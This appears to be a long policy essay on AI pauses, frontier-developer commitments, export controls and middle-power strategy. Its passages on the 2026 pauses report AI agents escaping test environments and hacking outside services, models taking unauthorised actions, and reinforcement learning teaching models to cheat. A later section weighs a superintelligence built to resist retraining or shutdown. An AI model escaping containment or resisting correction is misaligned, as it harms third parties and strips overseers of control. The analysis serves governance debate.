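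Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that the policy could easily be taken as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand.

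Critics also worried about the effect on others. Karnofsky considers several versions of this objection:

- *Rivals will weaken their own policies.* He replies that a company that made such a pledge only to look good would abandon it as soon as it hurt, which would discredit safety policies more than an open revision does.
- *Regulators will conclude that the companies' safety recommendations are cheap talk.* He thinks they might also conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He believes that both conclusions are mostly true.
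- *Anthropic should have kept the pledge until it had to invoke its escape clause, which might have caused useful public alarm.* He expects that nobody would have been alarmed, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. Other companies would only have learned that they could drop such commitments when they became inconvenient.

These replies are a good case against the old thresholds but a weaker one for having no fixed point at which the company must stop. Anthropic could have replaced the pledge with a narrower one that it could keep, for example a promise to suspend the relevant training for a set period after a serious loss of control. Karnofsky is wary of rigid promises in general because a company can't foresee which ones will still make sense, but a mistaken promise to stop for a few weeks would do little harm.

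### Would a pause by one company achieve anything?

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applied the same reasoning to AI systems that might soon design their own successors. It accepts that slowing down to gain time would probably be good for the world if it were possible, but argues that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

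Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agreed that a single laboratory would accomplish little by pausing. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI instead argued that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

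Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* objected that a company asking others to agree on when to stop will keep building until they do. A commercial motive is a reason to ask what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, though it wouldn't make the argument wrong.

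*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* replies that Anthropic ignores how others might react. The essay imagines Anthropic stopping work on improving its models for three months, putting everything into safety, letting outsiders verify this and asking its rivals to join. It argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure, because the heads of both have said they would stop if others did, and that politicians would see that the danger was real. The essay accepts that this is highly speculative but sees little risk that slower developers would catch up significantly in three months.

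That last claim now looks doubtful. By Raschka's December estimate, a three-month pause could use up almost all of the lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight model. Losing that much of the lead would be worthwhile only if the pause quickly brought in other developers or governments.

In the comments on the essay, one person argued that a company can make this move only once, that it would be very unlikely to lead to a global pause, and that Anthropic could gain credibility, talent and closer relationships with governments by carrying on. Another thought a pause would work better later, when more researchers at other laboratories were worried. A third contrasted the move with Mythos, where Anthropic had a specific concern that it could partly fix. This commenter thought outsiders would learn less if the company stopped over a vaguer danger and resumed without much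 progress. The author replied that losing control of an advanced AI is not a vague concern, and that uncertainty is no excuse for not trying if nobody has a better idea.

Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics. But he objects to promising such a pause in advance, because a company that stopped while the evidence was ambiguous might seem to be crying wolf.

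### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training that summer without an agreement between them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

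OpenAI described its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic announced its own about two weeks later, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, as a source of the problem. A model trained this way may learn to cheat or break rules to get the reward.

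| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" hacking ability | Two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government cybersecurity test |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run; many Astra workloads | Some training of unreleased models |
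| How long | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks |
| New safeguards | Stronger isolation from the internet, and monitors meant to alert staff within 30 minutes | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test, and less outgoing internet traffic |

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Smaller training runs continued during the longer hold on the largest one.

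OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. It also credits the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause may have contributed little. Later test results for GPT-6.2 Astra were less reassuring.

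Outsiders can estimate only roughly how far the pauses set the companies back. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a company would lose about half a point by halting completely for two weeks, and about one point by halting for four weeks. The real halts were partial, so the companies probably lost less. The two companies paused at about the same time and were level in November, so neither gained much on the other, and there is no sign that a third developer overtook them because of the pauses.

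The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's research more than the pauses did. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, the company can therefore run these models about 17% less. If that limited its progress, it would lose about nine weeks of progress a year.

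These pauses are a weak test of Anthropic's June argument. They were too short to change who was ahead, and each company had a specific problem that it could partly fix. The incidents alone gave both companies enough reason to stop, although some people in the industry attributed the pauses to an open letter in which AI employees had called for coordinated pacing.

The pauses provide more evidence about promises. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, partly because its own framework required stronger safeguards. It is debatable whether that delay was significant. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge, so a company may stop briefly without having promised to. Its pause also suggests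 that a company could have kept a promise to stop for a few weeks after a serious incident.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify. A rival can't plan around a pause it learns about only after it ends. Adler also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

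### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI has made two commitments that depend on what its rivals do, and they point in opposite directions. In its 2018 Charter, it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

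The other commitment is in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, so these terms may change.

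The Charter's promise to help a rival would improve the situation but weaken OpenAI's position. It could remove one reason to hurry at the most dangerous moment, and OpenAI's chips and researchers would give the leading project more time for safety. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to success. The promise also suits a race with a clear leader, because when two companies are level, each can claim that it is about to succeed first and that the other should help. OpenAI can hardly show that its promise is working unless it names a rival that would qualify or a test that a rival would have to pass.

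The Preparedness clause mainly protects OpenAI's position, and the reasoning behind it makes most sense for misuse. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack and a rival's unguarded model already gives 90 of them what they need. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards, it could help at most ten more. But the reasoning fails for loss of control, because one company's uncontrolled system doesn't make another's any safer, and a second such system adds another chance of disaster.

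Even for misuse, OpenAI's clause could gradually weaken safeguards. If several companies had similar clauses, one careless release could let each of them relax its safeguards a little, and each could then cite the others to justify relaxing them again. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, since the rival may keep getting worse. Announcing each change publicly would at least let outsiders see the decline. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safeguards pushes toward stronger protection, but it lapses as soon as one of them is careless, which is when OpenAI's clause begins to apply.

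### Safety work that a company would do anyway

A company has commercial reasons to make its models safe. Customers will leave if an AI agent deletes their files, and if the agent attacks another company, lawsuits and regulation may follow. In a simple economic model, the company keeps adding to its safety budget until another dollar spent there would earn no more than a dollar spent on better models.

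If so, more help with the same work may change very little. Suppose a charity pays for $10 million of monitoring research that a developer was about to fund itself. The developer can now spend that $10 million on something else, probably more capable models, so the world gets the same amount of safety research and slightly faster AI progress. The same could be true of an idealistic engineer who takes a safety job that somebody equally good would otherwise have filled.

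This argument applies only to work that the company would have done anyway, to the same standard and at the same time. Commercial pressure is strongest for fixing failures that customers can see, and much weaker for finding out whether a model is hiding its aims or for building tools that would let rivals check each other's compliance with an agreement. A person who cares about catastrophic risk may also notice when a fix only hides a problem, whereas someone who wanted a good test score would stop once the score improved.

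Public targets can also lead a company to do more than commerce requires. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse would be weaker without something like its scaling policy, although he is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort. A company that publishes a more efficient method also changes what makes commercial sense for its rivals. If somebody cut the computing power needed for monitoring from 20% of the total to 5%, some developers that now skip monitoring would probably adopt it.

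A company can estimate its real contribution by comparing what it did with what it would have done within a year if it cared only about profit. Work it would have done six months later anyway counts as six months of earlier protection, which may still matter a great deal when models improve this fast.

Good safety work may delay regulation by preventing the small, visible accidents that make governments act. Attacks like the one on Hugging Face raised concern that years of warnings had not. Developers should still try to prevent such accidents, because nobody can choose how large one will be, and the Hugging Face attack harmed companies that had not agreed to the risk. A developer can give governments much of the same warning by publishing its near misses, including embarrassing ones.

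## How a state can protect its position

A developer can slow down its own models, but most governments have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction. Several recent plans therefore take the race between American and Chinese developers as given. They set out how a middle power can keep its wealth, its security and some say in decisions while others build the most capable systems. Much depends on how far a state can trust the United States to keep supplying frontier AI to foreigners.

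### Four ways of living with dependence

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four pathways for states that can't lead in AI but want some control over how they use it.

| Pathway | What the state does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain that others need | The Netherlands, Taiwan | Nobody knows which parts will matter most in the 2030s |
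| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for access and security | United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities may change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other states | European Union | Members still rely on American cloud companies and models |
| Hedge | Combines systems from several foreign suppliers with some of its own | Japan, Singapore | It is costly to manage, and every supplier may become suspicious |

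A state that specialises also has to hold on to what it builds. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom, and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

The United Arab Emirates is its example of alignment from a position of strength. The country gave up hope of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre initiative. In return, it gained access to advanced American models and large investments in infrastructure. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains,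 in early 2026.

Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and location to bargain before committing. Other states could do the same. Chatham House advises them to put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending the arrangement, and to keep enough engineers at home to evaluate foreign systems and switch if the terms get worse.

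### What happened to foreign access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reported that none was from the European Union. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was among the first bodies outside the United States to try it.

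On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a general-purpose version with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

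Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that most of what the public knows is second-hand. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

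American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had accepted security conditions, DW reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

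The order covered all foreigners, so the United Arab Emirates had no more protection than any other foreign country. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints the Axios report, also reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

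Europe waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides argued over the terms for months. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after the model appeared, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If open-weight models catch up on hacking after six to seven months, as Barry's estimate suggests, ENISA lost about half its time to prepare. Access also depended on the developer. The EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber during the talks with Anthropic, a European Commission spokesperson said in the report that Ya Libnan reprinted.

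Britain's access got worse during the year. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving new models to the AI Security Institute, arguing that the United States should be the first to test American systems. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. But the institute already lacked that model on 10 September, so the request can't be the whole explanation. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

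In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They agreed to protect sensitive technology from theft and to set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The reported terms do not require the United States to share its frontier models.

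These events cover only eight months, and the one general cut-off was short. They show how fast Washington can withdraw access but are poor evidence of how likely it is to do so permanently. A change of government could also change the policy. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Head Topics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

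The June outage may have ended quickly partly because it also hit American customers. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer American businesses would complain. A contract would give a foreign customer little protection against being cut off, since the developer has to obey US law. But it could settle who pays for the interruption, which is why Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on suspension and export controls.

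### Keeping a choice between American and Chinese systems

A state that fears being cut off by a supplier can secure others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes this for a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. The members would keep buying American technology and using cheap Chinese open-weight models. They would also own enough technology, and be able to move their data and software between suppliers easily enough, that no single government could halt their most important services.

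Brookings calls this approach *modular sovereignty*. The members would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would decide how to use the results. They would also stockpile chips and keep open-weight models ready in case a supplier withdrew its models.

The coalition would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less established. China is already strong there, with 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. Hospitals, power grids and railways offer a better opening, because their regulators may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is, and a German or Japanese supplier could win that business.

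Governments would create the market through their own purchases. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year. If they committed 1% of that to suitable systems from coalition members, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the total public money offered in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres.

Brookings prefers firm orders to declarations because of what happened to two earlier European projects. Airbus had launch customers, its own balance sheet and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a planned European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

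The coalition would be short of money, since Brookings thinks it needs several hundred billion dollars and the most plausible public sources offer only tens of billions. It would still need American chips. Noetra, the Japanese robotics project that Brookings suggests starting with, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

Washington might object as well. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter stating that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

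A state that lost access to American models could fall back on the best open-weight ones, which are three to seven months behind. Most offices and factories could manage with that delay, but it would be more dangerous for people defending networks against attackers with newer models. The fallback also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models, which they may do less often.

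### Competing on adoption instead of development

Leicht and Ball recommend that middle powers compete on adopting AI, partly because these countries were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, so they can concentrate on using it well. Adoption costs far less than building frontier models. Middle powers also have working bureaucracies and industries that they can adapt to use AI, which the poorest countries lack.

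Leicht has since argued that industry could still give these countries a place in an AI economy. An AI might design a cancer drug, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the factory. He wants governments to modernise factories so that they work closely with frontier models, and to screen foreign purchases of manufacturing and robotics companies, whose owners might otherwise sell them too cheaply.

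Having the newest model is worth more when the rest of the economy moves faster. Suppose an American company finds a better battery material three months before its German rival. If each then needs 24 months to start production, the American battery arrives after 24 months and the German one after 27. If automation cuts the time to start production to three months, they arrive after three and six months, and the American company may already be testing a successor when its rival's battery comes out. Leicht expects small delays to add up like this as manufacturing speeds up.

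He also recommends flexible labour markets. If workers stay in jobs that AI does better, he argues, their employers will lose to more automated competitors and lay off more people later. This is unpopular advice for a government facing job losses, and nobody knows how many new tasks will still need people.

Adopting AI makes a country more dependent on its suppliers. Brookings warns that data will accumulate inside foreign systems and workers will learn skills tied to them, which makes switching harder. In a plan discussed below, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects heavy use to protect a country, because developers would lose more revenue by cutting it off. Both effects are real, but a country that provides only a few per cent of a developer's revenue would lose far more than the developer if it were cut off. Adoption makes a country richer, but it probably gives a small country little leverage.

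Leicht and Ball recognise that middle powers need lasting guarantees of access. Leicht proposes that they host data centres for American developers and demand in return that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale in the host country. He would have them sign these deals with companies because other disputes too easily upset treaties with Washington. If the US government later tried to cut off the host, the companies would have a commercial reason to lobby against it.

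The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived, but publicly disagreed with it and regained permission to serve foreigners within three weeks. In September, developers reportedly raised no objection to the request about Britain. They would have more to lose if the affected country hosted their data centres. Australia may become a test case, since it is one of a handful of countries where Anthropic is considering building data centres for training.

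### Building a frontier model together

Leicht thinks that owning a frontier model is the only sure protection against losing access to one. In June 2026 he estimated that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. His ideal group is the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan might prefer their own deals with the United States, so he would start with Canada and as much of Europe as possible.

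The cost averages $125 billion a year, so the EU would spend about 0.7% of its economic output if it paid for everything. By comparison, Brookings expects five large American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. Leicht expects his estimate to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that started at the end of 2027 would cost around $800 billion.

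The project would work like a private company, with top engineers, ample computing power and little political interference. Each member government would appoint someone to explain the engineers' needs to politicians and the politicians' concerns to engineers. Leicht would present the model as a strategic asset, like a warplane, because it might never earn back its cost.

It would need roughly three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its engineers would initially depend on American AI systems to write code. Washington could refuse to supply either, impose tariffs, or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht's counter-threat would be to restrict supplies of Dutch chip-making machines or Korean memory, but this is hard to carry out because those suppliers depend on American components and customers. Brookings rejects using such supplies as pressure because it would provoke the confrontation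 that middle powers want to avoid.

Leicht himself doubts that the project will happen, because treasuries would have to pay for a speculative venture with no clear business case. Davidson advises against trying because he thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up. If the Epoch index kept rising at the pace of recent years, it would gain 56 points during a four-year project, so the coalition would have to aim far beyond today's models.

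The project would also add a frontier developer to the race. The new developer might be more careful than the others, but a coalition that had spent $500 billion to catch up would find it hard to pause. This is a serious objection for a state that mainly fears loss of control, although the project is otherwise the most complete form of insurance.

### Trading support for access

Davidson thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, which could make the United States economically and militarily dominant. His 2026 plan relies on the US government still needing allies to beat China. Middle powers would help the United States and demand in return the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

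They would secure that access in several steps:

1. Host secure data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access. This also strengthens the developers' hand against their own government.
2. Adopt frontier AI widely, so that developers have more to lose by cutting them off.
3. Invest heavily in the developers once these are listed on the stock market, again in return for guarantees.
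4. Support American foreign policy, so that Washington benefits from keeping its allies strong.
5. Build a relationship with China that makes it a credible alternative, and ultimately be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States.
6. Much later, demand *kill switches*, which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise to share frontier AI.

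Davidson also wants middle powers to build factories, robots and power supplies. Those with nuclear weapons should keep enough of them safe from attack to be able to retaliate.

Secure access might be enough to keep middle powers economically important indefinitely. Davidson reasons that AI produces value only in combination with other things, such as factories, suppliers and expert knowledge, and that most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 30% of the gains and 60% of the rest went to other countries, those countries would receive 42% of the total. If AI companies kept 80%, that share would fall to 12%. These figures are illustrative, and the larger share depends on developers competing on price.

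The threat to turn to China is the plan's harshest step, and Davidson accepts that it is far outside what governments would consider today. China could supply models, but it lacks the chips to run them for many new customers. The countries with the best chokepoints also rely on the United States for components or defence. A state that openly prepared to switch might lose American access before it had secured anything from China. For the kill switches to work, the United States would also have to let foreigners threaten its most valuable infrastructure and then not use superintelligence to disarm them.

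### Asking for a superintelligence that refuses to dominate

If the United States still looked likely to gain total dominance, Davidson proposes that middle powers demand a pause. He thinks the United States might refuse, especially if it believed the risk from unaligned AI was low, and a pause would only postpone the problem. He therefore proposes that they also demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse ever to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, though it could still help the United States outgrow every other economy.

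On an optimistic view, the United States would lose little from this. It could still become as rich and safe as it liked, and would give up only the ability to conquer countries it doesn't want to conquer. Its allies would keep cooperating and have no reason to attack its data centres.

Davidson also explains that the United States might consider the demand insane because a binding promise would require it to hand military and political power to AI permanently. A promise that the government could later undo would protect nobody, so the AI would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, switch it off, replace it with a more powerful system, change the law or send the army to destroy its data centres.

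Verification would be just as difficult. Other countries would have to inspect how a developer had trained the AI and also know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares judging the latter to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks governments would more likely hand over control gradually, with no clear moment after which people could no longer take it back.

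A more basic objection is that if nobody can retrain or switch off an AI, nobody can correct its mistakes. If its designers had misunderstood what respecting sovereignty requires, every country would have to live with the error. Making the AI harder to change would strengthen the guarantee against American domination, but it would also increase the harm if the AI's goals were wrong.

More modest demands avoid most of this danger. Davidson suggests that middle powers start now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Their first steps would be to ask to see the rules that govern how AI systems in the US government behave, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Such rules would be reversible, so they would protect allies less, but governments could adopt and check them much sooner.

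Davidson, who lives in the United Kingdom, also lists reasons why stronger middle powers might be bad for the world. A larger number of powerful states could mean more wars and competition, and dangerous technologies such as biological weapons would be harder to control. Alerting middle powers to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

### The Vassal's Wager

Allying with a superpower looks much riskier if one superpower may soon become unchallengeable. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., AI Scenarios, 2025) calls this strategy the *Vassal's Wager*, a bet by a middle power that its patron will win the race to superintelligence and treat it well afterwards. For the bet to succeed, the patron must develop superintelligence first, avoid a war with its rivals and keep control of its AI. It must then respect the ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could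 do nothing if it didn't.

The danger of war comes from the losing side, because a superpower that could see its rival was about to gain permanent dominance might attack the rival's AI programme while it still could.

The chance that the wager succeeds is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The values below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

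| Condition | Probability | Chance that everything so far has gone well |
|---|---|---|
| The patron wins the race | 60% | 60% |
| It avoids a great-power war | 80% | 48% |
| It keeps control of its AI | 70% | 34% |
| It respects the ally afterwards | 70% | 24% |

Each condition is more likely than not, but the ally has less than a 25% chance of keeping its position. If every condition had a probability of 90%, that chance would still be only 66%. For it to reach 80%, each condition would need a probability of about 95%.

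Allying may still be the better choice when the figure is low, because war and loss of control would also threaten a neutral state. With these numbers, neutrality is better only if whichever superpower won would be more than 42% (0.6 × 0.7) likely to respect a neutral country. That assumes that the patron's rival would never respect the ally and the alliance does not change the risk of war. A state that hosts American bases might be in more danger than a neutral one if war came.

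The argument also depends on strong assumptions about progress. AI must automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, so that the leader's systems improve themselves and its advantage keeps growing. That advantage must then produce overwhelming military power before rivals can catch up or find countermeasures. Finally, states must fail to reach an agreement that stops the race in time. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the patron will probably continue to need allies, who can still bargain or change sides.

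The evidence from late 2026 is inconclusive. AI already speeds up AI research, but the leading developers remain close together, and several experts doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues don't forecast in detail what would happen if progress levelled off, but they warn that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, and that middle powers would lose influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

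A government can include its uncertainty about progress in the calculation. Suppose an ally has a 24% chance of keeping its position if progress is fast enough to make one power dominant, and an 85% chance otherwise. Its overall chance is about 67% if it considers the fast case 30% likely, but about 42% if it considers that case 70% likely.

An ally can also worsen its own bet by helping its patron race faster. If sending more chips raised the patron's chance of winning from 60% to 63%, the ally's overall chance would rise from 23.5% to 24.7%. But if the faster race also reduced the chance of keeping control from 70% to 65%, the ally's overall chance would instead fall to 22.9%. Even a purely selfish ally should therefore ask for safety measures in exchange for its help. Amadori and colleagues would prefer middle powers to avoid the bet and join a treaty to prevent superintelligence.

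## Coalitions and threats meant to stop the race

Middle powers could also try to stop the race. The group that described the Vassal's Wager has proposed a treaty under which these states would put economic pressure, and as a last resort military pressure, on anyone trying to build superintelligence. Other writers expect rival great powers to restrain each other by threatening to disable any AI project that endangers them.

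### A treaty that can start without the superpowers

Members of the proposed treaty would stop dangerous AI research at home and let other members check that they had done so. The rules for checking could follow a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Signatories of that draft would not have to enforce its ban on outsiders, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), though they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The middle-power treaty is tougher on outsiders:

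1. Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members.
2. Penalties grow as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous. They start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
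3. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

The treaty would list each breach and its penalty in advance, and all members would respond together. An outsider would then know what to expect, and could not easily single out one member for retaliation, because none would have acted first.

None of this would take effect until the members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a state could sign without having to pay for sanctions too weak to work. This solves part of the problem in the earlier example of twenty states, where each state lost by paying alone. Once the treaty was in force, a state might still prefer to let others pay, but the trade restrictions would make staying outside more expensive as membership grew.

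The proposal is meant to lead the superpowers to eventually compete to join the coalition. If China joined first, the United States would face both China and the coalition, and vice versa, so each would have a reason not to be the last one outside.

The claim of self-defence is legally doubtful. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of another draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also invokes Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike first, and those who accept it usually require an attack to be imminent and other options to have run out. Those conditions would be hard to meet for a training run that will last for months and whose danger experts dispute. The treaty's members could promise not to object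 to one another's actions, but they couldn't waive the rights of a state that hadn't joined.

### Which states could bring it into force

The International Monetary Fund estimated world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and the United Nations put the world's population at about 8.2 billion. The members would therefore need a combined output of about $23 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion.

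| Group | Share of output | Share of population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The rich democracies in the second row, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

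Population is by far the harder threshold for the rich democracies to meet. India, with almost 18% of the world's people, could meet most of it alone. Without India or China, the group in the second row would need at least four more large developing countries. But India has refused for decades to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers it discriminatory, and it could object in the same way to an AI ban proposed by countries with better models.

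Output is the harder threshold for developing countries and for any coalition without the EU. India, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil and Mexico together produce only about 19% of world output. Even India and the EU would fall short if Germany, France or Italy stayed out. Counting output by purchasing power would help poorer countries, because it more than doubles India's share.

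Neither threshold measures leverage over AI. Taiwan would add less than 1% to either total, although its factories matter more to the race than most large economies. India and the EU together would have the Dutch chip-making machines but not Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory chips. If the treaty also required members to hold a minimum share of the chip supply chain, its entry into force would be a better sign that they could affect the race.

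### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. A state that races to build superintelligence may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers them if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects such sabotage has little reason to attempt the project.

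*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. The threatened actions range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. But vulnerability alone does not deter anyone, and the reported results of the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi don't mention any level of AI that either side would act to prevent.

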